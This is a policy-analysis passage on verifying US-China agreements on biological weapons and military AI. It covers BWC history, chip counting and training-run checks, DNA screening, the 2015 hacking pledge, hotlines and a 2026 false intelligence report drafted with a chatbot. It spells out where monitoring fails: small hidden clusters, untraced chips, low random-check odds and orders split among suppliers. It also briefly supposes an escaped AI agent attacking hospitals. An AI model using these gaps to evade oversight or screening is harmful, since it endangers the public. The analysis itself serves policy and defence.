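The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) left out inspections partly because the Soviet Union opposed them and partly because the major powers thought biological weapons had little military value. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Members also agreed to exchange annual forms about their laboratories and biodefence work, starting in 1987, but many don't submit them.

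The weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention became obvious when it emerged that the Soviet Union had run an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. In 1995 governments began negotiating a legally binding protocol to check compliance. The 2001 draft would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited randomly selected sites from these declarations and investigated alleged violations.

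On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. His first main reason was that the protocol would not make it easier to tell whether a country was complying, because so many ordinary laboratories can make biological weapons and a cheating country would use one it had not declared. His second was that inspection visits would put the secrets of American biodefence and drug companies at risk.

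The first objection was right about what the visits could prove, but it rested on a high standard. Random visits would at least have made it riskier to hide a programme inside a declared laboratory, and an investigation after a suspicious outbreak could have gathered evidence that no government can now demand. Critics also pointed out that the United States had pushed to weaken the visits that it later criticised as weak. The negotiations ended that year without a protocol.

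### The working group in 2026

Members returned to the subject in 2022 and set up a working group to strengthen the convention, including on compliance and verification. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block the result. It did not finish its work in December 2025 and scheduled three more weeks of meetings for 2026. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) recorded only "modest progress" on the last day of the February meeting.

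Delegates came closer to agreement at the August meeting. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the convention's secretariat calculated that they had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, some of it only informally. But no government has to honour the agreed paragraphs unless the group adopts the whole document. Russia and Iran had raised the main objections at recent meetings, and in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification.

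The last five days of talks run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

Even if the current talks succeed, they would not bring inspectors soon. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* describes an earlier draft that proposed another working group with a mandate to develop verification measures, which might or might not be legally binding. The current talks are largely about what that group may discuss.

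The United States and China have also argued there over a sentence in the draft that refers to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists that experts from Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped to write. Washington wanted to delete the sentence. Beijing had already accepted a change from "endorse" to "acknowledge" and refused to go further. If the two governments can't easily agree to mention a voluntary code that scientists from both countries helped to write, they are unlikely to agree soon on who may enter their laboratories.

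### Trump's AI verification system

Trump's speech to the UN on 23 September 2025 seemed to reverse more than two decades of American policy. He called on every nation to join in "ending the development of biological weapons once and for all" (Washington Times, 2025). He promised his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role.

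He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and The Trench, a blog on disarmament whose author has attended BWC meetings for 29 years, found no document explaining the plan. The United States did not submit a working paper to the December meeting in Geneva. It held a lunchtime event instead, at which Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways in which AI could help:

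- fill in and analyse the annual forms;
- flag research that might be dangerous;
- monitor supply chains;
- detect outbreaks early and trace their source;
- screen orders for synthetic DNA.

He said that AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures". He returned to verification in his last paragraph and called for "new thinking", but did not mention AI. The other American speakers hardly touched on verification, and they avoided a question about how anyone would test such a system and keep people's confidence in it. The Trench concluded that Trump had nothing concrete in mind when he spoke of an "AI verification system". That seems fair, since American diplomats were still resisting legally binding language eight months later.

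China has long called for a binding protocol with verification, and in October 2021 it issued a joint statement with Russia urging governments to resume the negotiations that stopped in 2001. Software run by the United States would not meet that demand. Trump also gave China little reason to welcome his proposal when he introduced it by blaming the Covid-19 pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas".

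An AI system could still help by comparing a country's annual forms with scientific papers, patents, job advertisements, equipment purchases and satellite images, in many languages. It could flag, for example, an institute that reported no work on anthrax but had just advertised for anthrax specialists. It could not observe work inside a building or determine a scientist's intentions, and it would have little information about a military laboratory that published nothing.

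False alarms would be another problem. Suppose five of 10,000 monitored laboratories are doing prohibited work, and the system catches 80 percent of those five but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. It would flag four guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones, so a flagged laboratory would have only about a 2 percent chance of being guilty. Narrowing the list from 10,000 laboratories to about 204 would greatly help inspectors, but the BWC has no inspectors. Lewis noted, in arguing against a treaty, that remote verification is difficult without consent.

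A system that "everyone can trust" would also be hard to build. If American engineers built it, China would suspect that they had trained it to find Chinese violations. Publishing its code and data might reduce that suspicion, but would also help a cheating country avoid detection.

### Finding computers and counting chips

A limit on what AI models can do would need other checks, because a model is a file that an inspector can't photograph or weigh. Most proposals therefore start with the hardware. Training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of electricity and come from very few factories.

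Satellites can find the largest data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as a facility shrinks. It measures size in H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A site with 10,000 of them uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or hotel. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The paper cites an automatic classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed all four smaller ones.

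The 10,000-chip detection limit comes from that one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But a government trying to hide a site might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Counting chips may be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) preferred it in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, partly because many small data centres can work together on one model. Inspectors would record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was still where its owner said. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need.

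The chips already in use are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that companies own about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and that public sources link 15.7 million of them to a particular owner. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so a bilateral count would require access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's records.

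### Showing what a training run did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what those chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit set out a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an AI model:

1. From time to time, each chip stores a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the model it is helping to train.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the code and saved versions of the model.
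3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check that their stored hashes match the record.
4. They repeat short parts of the training to confirm that the declared data and code really turn one saved version into the next.

A large secret training run is hard to hide from random chip inspections. Suppose a country has one million chips and uses 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, for forbidden training. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that none of them was used for that training is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

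Repeating the training requires computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". American inspectors would want to be sure that a Chinese computer had not been rigged to fake the result, and China would want to be sure that the inspectors could not copy its model.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such ideas into six largely separate layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one might still be caught by another.

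| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Make chips keep a record of their work for confidential analysis | Basic versions exist, but a determined government could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research and testing |
| Sensors | Measure power use, for example, to see whether the declared work accounts for it | Needs research and testing |
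| Whistleblower programmes | Protect and encourage staff who report violations | Could start soon |
| Staff interviews | Look for contradictions in what employees say | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use |

The verification layers that are ready depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work in a country where reporting a violation could mean prison. Baker and colleagues were optimistic about the technical layers because they could think of a plausible solution to every problem they found, but engineers have yet to build many of those solutions or test them against attack.

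Scher and Thiergart similarly judged that inspectors could begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but that most other methods need years of research. One exception might be a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. They thought engineers could design and test one in under two years.

### Testing models and controlling access

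Inspectors might also test a model before its release, for example to measure how much it helps a novice plan a biological attack. They would first have to confirm that the developer had given them the model it meant to release. A secure chip could do this by running the agreed test on a model with a known hash, without showing the model to the inspectors or letting the developer change the test. Current chips may not be secure enough to resist an attack by a government.

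The tests themselves are a more basic weakness. Scher and Thiergart wrote that the science of evaluating models is in its early stages, so a perfectly secure test might still measure the wrong thing. If a model designs a virus, the only conclusive way to learn whether the virus is dangerous is to make it, which no agreement could permit. Governments would also hesitate to share good test questions, because weapons-makers could use them to work out what they need to know.

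Access to a model is easier to check while the model stays on its owner's computers. The owner can record who uses it, and inspectors could examine whether the owner verifies customers and blocks dangerous requests. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip features or network taps might prove that no copy of the model had left the data centre.

Once a company publishes a model's weights, these checks lose most of their value. Inspectors could easily tell that a company had broken a ban on publication, because the weights would be online for anyone to find. But punishing the company would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

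### Why small biological models escape

The methods for checking computers suit large general-purpose models best, and a specialised biological model can be tiny by comparison. Evo, which learned from the genomes of microbes and the viruses that infect them, is one of the models behind the working viruses that Stanford and the Arc Institute reported in 2025. It has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in training as

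6 × parameters × pieces of data = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.3 × 10²²

An H100 chip running at a realistic speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, so training Evo would take one chip about 8,750 hours. A group of 128 chips would finish in less than three days. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, a general model from 2023, took more than 1,500 times as much computation as training Evo.

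Koopmanschap and Barten collected the computing thresholds in four proposed international agreements. The strictest proposal would ban training above 10²⁴ calculations, and it is the only one that would monitor runs as small as Evo's. The largest version of Evo 2, a much bigger biological model from 2025, needed roughly 2 × 10²⁴ calculations, which would break that ban. But it trained on about 2,000 chips, far fewer than the 10,000 that satellites can reliably detect.

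Random checks fail at this scale too. If 128 of a country's one million chips are training a forbidden biological model, inspecting 300 chips gives only about a 4 percent chance of finding one. Inspectors would have to check about 23,000 chips for a 95 percent chance.

Scher and Thiergart's most practical way to prevent a large secret training run would have the same gap. They suggest dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with connections to the outside so slow that the groups can answer users' questions but can't train a large model together. A single group could still train Evo.

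Baker and colleagues designed their six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and they warn that small models may be enough for narrow military purposes. Governments could set a lower threshold for biological models, but they would then have to monitor university clusters and hospitals. The methods are still useful for verifying a rule that the most capable general models must pass a biological test before release, because those models need large data centres.

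### From a model to a laboratory

A biologist at a small private company might secretly want to make a dangerous virus and hope that AI will help her. Several people could stop her along the way, and each would see different evidence.

Suppose someone wants AI help with making a dangerous virus. She first asks a leading commercial chatbot, which refuses, and the company may notice her questions and suspend her account. She then downloads an open biological model that passed every test before release. Its developer had left out data on viruses that infect humans, so she retrains it with that data on a few chips. Satellites, chip registries and inspectors at large data centres would all miss this.

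**The DNA order.** She now needs physical material, which gives the supplier a reason to ask who she is and what she wants. On 5 November 2026, 15 months late, the White House issued the DNA screening policy that Trump had ordered in 2025. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded biologists must buy DNA and desktop synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check customers, screen every order of at least 50 DNA letters with approved software, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. New desktop synthesisers must not run any job that the software has not authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

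It does not cover this biologist, because her company takes no federal money. Her supplier may screen all its customers anyway, but if it sells only to private buyers it has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), published in China Science Daily, reports other gaps that specialists found. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that the 50-letter minimum would let someone spread an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules don't apply to desktop machines already in use, or outside the United States.

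Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argued that requirements for selling to the American market could spread screening to foreign suppliers through economic incentives, without a treaty. For example, a Chinese supplier that wanted American university customers would have to meet the American standard.

Screening is also unusually easy to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which will approve the software, plans to test suppliers as well. Each government could let the other send its suppliers harmless test orders that the software should flag, which wouldn't require either side to reveal military secrets. If suppliers filled 10 of 50 test orders without asking questions, the screening would need work.

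If the DNA arrives, she needs a laboratory, living cells, safety equipment and time. A colleague may ask what she is doing, or a safety officer may find materials that don't match her project. In the United States, a policy of 28 July 2026 restricts dangerous gain-of-function research. Cobb (2026) writes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that it replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with an assessment of what the research could lead to. This works better for AI-designed organisms, which would not be on a list, but somebody still has to know that the work is happening.

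Some invented numbers show how much each stage could matter. Suppose safeguards on commercial models stop half of attempts, DNA screening stops 90 percent of the remainder, and laboratory oversight stops half of those left. Out of 1,000 attempts, 500 get past the model, 50 past the supplier and 25 past the laboratory. If everyone uses an open model instead, the first stage stops no attempts and 50 get past all three. If they also find a supplier that doesn't screen, the number rises to 500. In practice, a skilled attacker would look for the weakest point at every stage, so more than 25 might get through even with all three safeguards in place.

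Now suppose the same biologist works for a government's secret weapons programme. The government can train a model on its own computers, make DNA on its own machines and approve its own laboratory, so everyone who might have stopped her works for the same government she does. Screening that protects both countries from terrorists therefore gives neither much assurance about what the other's military is doing.

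A defector, an intercepted message or an inspection of the laboratory might expose the programme. Inspectors could sequence what they found in the laboratory's freezers, but they could not tell from an unfamiliar virus whether its makers wanted a weapon or a vaccine. They would learn more from production equipment, animal tests with aerosols, or plans for delivering the virus, none of which they would find in a data centre.

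If the virus escaped or someone used it, investigators would have to work backwards from the patients. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* recommends investing in microbial forensics, which tries to trace an organism to its source. Investigators would need early samples and laboratory records, but the government most able to provide them might be the one under suspicion.

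## Mistrust, and what can be agreed without inspections

When no inspector can check a promise, governments judge each other largely by past behaviour. Washington and Beijing each think the other has broken many promises and abused many talks. The closest precedent for the AI pledges is a promise about hacking that Obama and Xi made in 2015, which also concerned behaviour that is easy to hide and had no inspectors.

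### The hacking pledge of 2015

American companies had complained for years that hackers working for the Chinese state were stealing their designs and business plans. On 16 September 2015 Obama called this "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Nine days later, during Xi's visit, the Obama administration (2015) announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by computer. The two sides also promised to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases promptly, and planned to review those answers twice a year. SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage* reports that they also agreed to set up a hotline for problems arising in this process.

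The pledge covered only theft for commercial advantage, so both governments could go on stealing military and diplomatic secrets. A Chinese hacker who copied an American engine design for the air force had arguably kept the pledge. Giving the same file to a company building airliners would have broken it, though the victim would have seen the same intrusion in both cases.

The best public evidence on compliance came from FireEye, an American security company, which studied 262 break-ins by groups that it believed were Chinese. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* reports that FireEye counted more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016. The count fell by about two a month over the first 15 months and by more than three a month over the next ten, which included the pledge. The pledge probably explains only part of the fall, because the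 United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014 and Xi was reorganising the armed forces.

The hacking continued. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* counted 13 suspected Chinese groups that broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016. In June 2016 a senior American official told reporters that the government was not ready to declare China fully compliant (Fortune, 2016). The Council on Foreign Relations warned that the hackers might have become harder to detect or switched to other victims. It cited the Russian security company Kaspersky's report that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

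In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (The Washington Times, 2018). But he also said that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically, according to Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US?* Beijing has consistently denied stealing commercial secrets. The pledge most likely helped to reduce the theft for two or three years, then became much less effective as relations worsened.

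An article in Lawfare, an American website on law and security, argues that private companies encouraged compliance by giving both governments evidence of it. They could do this because the thefts happened on their customers' networks. Security companies might similarly notice an AI agent attacking a power grid, but none of them monitors the targeting software in Chinese or American drones.

### Suspended talks and unanswered calls

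In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. China responded by cancelling several sets of military talks, including regular meetings on safety at sea. It did not agree to resume them until the Woodside summit 15 months later. In July 2024 it suspended talks on arms control because of US arms sales to Taiwan.

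American officials argue that safety talks matter most when relations are bad. Chinese officials reply that Washington cannot arm Taiwan and expect normal military contacts. Some Chinese analysts say crisis hotlines, like seat belts for drivers, let American forces take more risks near China's coast. This argument has some logic, since fear of a collision may keep some American ships and aircraft away. But to deter them this way, China must accept a greater risk of collision, which could kill Chinese crews too.

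The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone line since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Beijing said that the balloon was a civilian airship and that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, gave a more structural reason: nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

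If she is right, an unanswered call doesn't necessarily mean that China is hiding something or preparing to fight. An American commander would still have to decide what to do in the meantime, and might assume the worst.

Xi agreed to the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons four months after China suspended arms control talks. He was apparently willing to state a principle while refusing the talks that could have made it more detailed.

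### Accusations about biological weapons

In its annual reports on arms control, the US State Department assesses that China had a biological weapons programme during the Cold War and says it can't tell whether China ever eliminated the programme. It also raises concerns about Chinese military research on toxins. China says it has never had biological weapons.

Beijing has accusations of its own. It has demanded that the United States open Fort Detrick, the army's biodefence centre in Maryland, to international investigators. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Chinese officials repeated Russian claims that the United States was running military biological laboratories there. That November, only China joined Russia in voting for a UN Security Council investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. UN officials had said they knew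 of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

Neither government has proved its case in public. The documents Russia produced to support the charge about Ukraine mostly described ordinary public health work. The American charge against China is more plausible, but it depends partly on intelligence that outsiders can't examine. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors who could settle either dispute, so even a government that had complied would struggle to prove it.

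The dispute over the origin of Covid-19 has deepened the mistrust. In April 2025 the White House published a web page blaming the pandemic on a laboratory in Wuhan, and later that month a Chinese government paper suggested that the virus might have appeared first in the United States. An official who proposed joint work on AI and dangerous viruses would first have to overcome these accusations.

### Chip controls and the fear of a hidden aim

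On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department released a rule on AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

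The limit equals the maximum power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far less than the data centres that train leading general-purpose models have, but more than enough to train a small biological model such as Evo.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the summit. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. Bessent, who helped create the AI dialogue with China, runs the Treasury, so he was also responsible for part of the rule.

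Chinese officials protested the next day, though Xi still went ahead with the summit. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun said the rule went against the two sides' "common understandings". The commerce ministry called it a departure from the leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither article quotes an official saying which understanding Washington had broken.

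China's broader complaint is that Washington uses safety to preserve its lead. The Straits Times reports that Beijing sees many American technology controls this way and argues that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. Bessent gave Beijing some grounds for suspicion when, according to the same newspaper, he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He said this in the interview in which he described the human-control pledge. Although he called the pledge a separate matter, a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted both shared rules and a permanent advantage.

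Many Americans have the opposite fear. Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, and War on the Rocks quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Lewis suspects that China would use negotiations to hamper American progress, and writes that there is precedent for this in both Soviet and Chinese behaviour. But he thinks unilateral export controls can't replace an agreement.

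Both fears are reasonable, because most limits on AI would affect one country more than the other. A cap on the computing power used for training might lock in the American lead, while a long pause would give Chinese companies time to catch up. The two countries should find it easier to agree on promises that do not affect who is ahead, such as answering a crisis hotline or requiring that only a person can order a nuclear strike.

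### When restraint pays

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help identify promises that could hold despite this much mistrust. Suppose that each country either restrains itself or doesn't. The invented numbers below measure how well each country does, with the American result first.

| | China restrains itself | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
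| **United States does not** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China restrains itself, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 4 by cheating. If China doesn't, the United States gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by cheating. The United States therefore gains 1 by cheating, whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both cheat and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it, because a president who was certain that China would comply would still gain by cheating.

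A penalty can solve it. Let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating, and L the loss that the cheater then suffers. Cheating gains 1 but costs p × L on average, so restraint holds only if

p × L ≥ 1

The loss has to be at least 2 if the chance of detection is 50 percent, and at least 10 if the chance is 10 percent. It need not come from sanctions. If discovery ended the cooperation for a year, the cheater would get 1 that year instead of 3, and that loss of 2 would be just enough at a 50 percent chance of detection.

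Now suppose that a lone cheater gets only 2 instead of 4, while the other numbers stay the same. Cheating no longer pays against a country that complies, because 3 is better than 2. If q is the chance that the other side complies, then:

- restraint gives 3q + 0(1 − q) = 3q;
- cheating gives 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q.

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when 3q ≥ 1 + q, that is, when q is at least 0.5. Neither country needs inspectors or penalties as long as each thinks the other at least 50 percent likely to comply. Mistrust can still ruin the deal, because if a country puts that likelihood at 40 percent, restraint gives it 1.2 and cheating gives it 1.4. The trust required also rises with the harm that a betrayed country suffers. If that country got −2 instead of 0, each side would need to be at least 75 percent confident that the other would comply.

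The hacking pledge of 2015 was a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that steals designs benefits whether or not its rival steals too. Security companies made detection more likely, and Washington was threatening sanctions. But a penalty deters cheating only to the extent that complying would avoid it. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on China for several reasons, including technology theft. If Chinese leaders expected tariffs whatever their hackers did, the threat no longer gave them a reason to comply. The chip rule of November 2026 creates a similar problem. If Washington tightens its controls regardless of what China does about military AI, it can't also use them as a penalty for breaking an AI pledge.

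The Lima pledge fits the milder case. A leader who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons while his rival keeps a person in charge gains little and risks a fatal mistake. He might reconsider if he thought the other side had automated its own launches and could destroy his command centre in minutes. So some confidence in the other side still matters, even for a promise that both want to keep.

Bessent's narrow version, that a person must be involved in launching a major operation, also fits the milder case, because a commander rarely gains much by letting software start a war. His broad version is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. In a drone battle, the side that doesn't wait for human approval may win whether or not the other side waits, and neither side can easily prove what the other did.

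DNA screening is easier to agree on without inspections than a ban on powerful biological models, because each country benefits from screening whatever the other does. The ban looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both kept it.

In practice, neither government knows how much the other would gain by cheating. A Chinese general who believes the United States would gain 4 by cheating will expect it to cheat, even if American leaders privately think they would gain only 2. Talks can help by changing such beliefs, which is easier than changing what either country would gain.

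### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The hotline set up in 1963 was a teleprinter link because the two sides thought a written text would be less open to misunderstanding than a conversation through interpreters. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the 1967 war in the Middle East, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to help the ship, not to join the war.

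The hotline worked, but it did not make its users honest. In December 1979 President Jimmy Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, although Soviet troops had just killed that government's leader. The dispute did not come from a misunderstanding, which the hotline could have cleared up.

War on the Rocks traces the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, back to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. Since 2013 the American and Russian centres have also handled communication about cyber crises. They send routine notifications as well as urgent messages, so their staff practise using the link when nothing is wrong.

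A telephone in the capital was of little use to a captain when another warship was heading straight for his. American and Soviet ships harassed each other throughout the 1960s, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 required crews to signal their intentions and barred them from shining searchlights at the bridges of the other side's ships or simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at them. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints.

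Dangerous incidents became less common, and when large American and Soviet fleets gathered in the Mediterranean during the 1973 war, they mostly kept to the rules. The agreement needed no inspectors because the crew of a threatened ship could see the violation. It also suited both navies, which had valuable ships to lose and did not want to start a war by accident. In terms of the payoff example, a captain gained very little by breaking the rules alone.

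The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement did not settle where ships were allowed to go. In February 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships sailing through waters off Crimea. Washington said international law allowed the passage, which Moscow disputed. Rules on safe behaviour were of limited use when one side wanted the other to leave.

### Collisions between American and Chinese forces

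The same disagreement has weakened the arrangements between the United States and China. Their maritime agreement of January 1998 created regular safety meetings but, unlike the 1972 agreement, set no rules for crews. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island, and China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials by telephone. When the two sides later met under the agreement, the Americans wanted to discuss how pilots should fly, while the Chinese wanted the surveillance flights to stop.

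In November 2014 the two governments added two memoranda. One provides for notice of major military activities, and the other sets rules for encounters at sea. In 2015 they added rules for encounters in the air. The rules gave crews common signals and standards. The two forces had no fatal collision in the decade after 2014, but they had also had none between 2001 and 2014, so this is weak evidence that the rules worked.

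There were many near misses. In 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 40 metres of the USS *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In October 2023 the Pentagon said that Chinese aircraft had made more than 180 risky intercepts in two years, more than in the previous decade. Beijing blamed the United States for sending ships and aircraft so close to China. The memoranda are voluntary, and a Chinese commander who wants to drive American forces away may see a little danger as useful.

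These arrangements work poorly for uncrewed craft. In December 2016 the Chinese navy picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines while the ship operating it was nearby, and returned it five days later. Nobody was hurt, and both governments knew what had happened. If the drone had carried weapons and its software had treated the Chinese boat as a threat, the officers on both ships might have had only seconds to intervene.

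An AI version of the 1972 agreement could avoid some of these problems by regulating what crews can see. Armed drones might have to keep their distance from crewed ships, show a distinctive light, and turn away on an agreed radio signal. A captain could test the last rule by sending the signal. The American think-tank CNAS (2021) recommended that countries take the less demanding step of developing standards for sharing information and notifying each other about systems that use AI.

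### The false report of spring 2026

The two governments agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but an event that spring suggests how hard it may be to know when to use it. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN how an American report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises their account of what happened:

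1. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other.
4. The military moved to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board it, and aircraft took off.
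5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to write it and called off the boarding.

Four people told CNN that the military had moved towards an interception, and two of them described the boarding party. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from one unnamed source, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* exaggerated this to "World War III". China would have been furious about a boarding but might not have fought, since in 1993 it let inspectors search the *Yinhe* after a similar false American claim.

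People made every military decision in this case, so the boarding would have complied with both versions of the pledge that Bessent later described. The report's format made the error harder to notice. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. The boarding was prevented because somebody had the time and authority to question the evidence, as meaningful human control requires.

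The incident channel would probably not have helped before the boarding, because the officers didn't know they were dealing with an AI incident. A better trigger would be any dangerous military event that one side can't explain. Even then, the Americans might not have called, because asking about the cargo would have revealed to China that they were watching the ship, and they might not have believed the answer.

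The channel would have been more useful if the boarding had gone ahead. Washington could have told Beijing that it had acted on a mistake, that the crew was safe and that the ship was free to leave. Chinese commanders would then have had less reason to treat the boarding as the start of a blockade.

That would work only if somebody in Beijing answered. Freeman's account of Chinese decision-making suggests that a duty officer would wait for instructions. The governments could agree in advance on a few short replies that an officer may send without permission, such as "We have received your message" and "We are investigating". These would not commit China to anything, and the Americans would at least know that the silence was not deliberate.

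An explanation is also hard to make believable, since a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident too. The caller could make it more credible by including something the other side can check. If an American AI agent had escaped and was attacking Chinese hospitals, Washington could send the addresses of the computers it was using. Chinese engineers could then block those addresses and see within minutes whether the attacks stopped.

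### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

The most developed recent ideas come from a track-two dialogue that the Brookings Institution, a think-tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Experts in such dialogues don't speak for their governments, though officials may follow what they say. In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published separate American and Chinese proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*.

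Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and control or its strategically important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack couldn't tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. As The Straits Times describes it, her rule would not ban these attacks, since an American or Chinese commander could still order one.

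A rule that only humans may order attacks on nuclear command systems would reduce the risk of an accidental attack. That matters because a country that loses contact with its missiles may think a nuclear strike is coming. The rule would be easier to accept because neither side would give up much, since few commanders would want software to take that risk by itself. But it would still allow attacks ordered by humans, and the victim might panic just as much after one of those.

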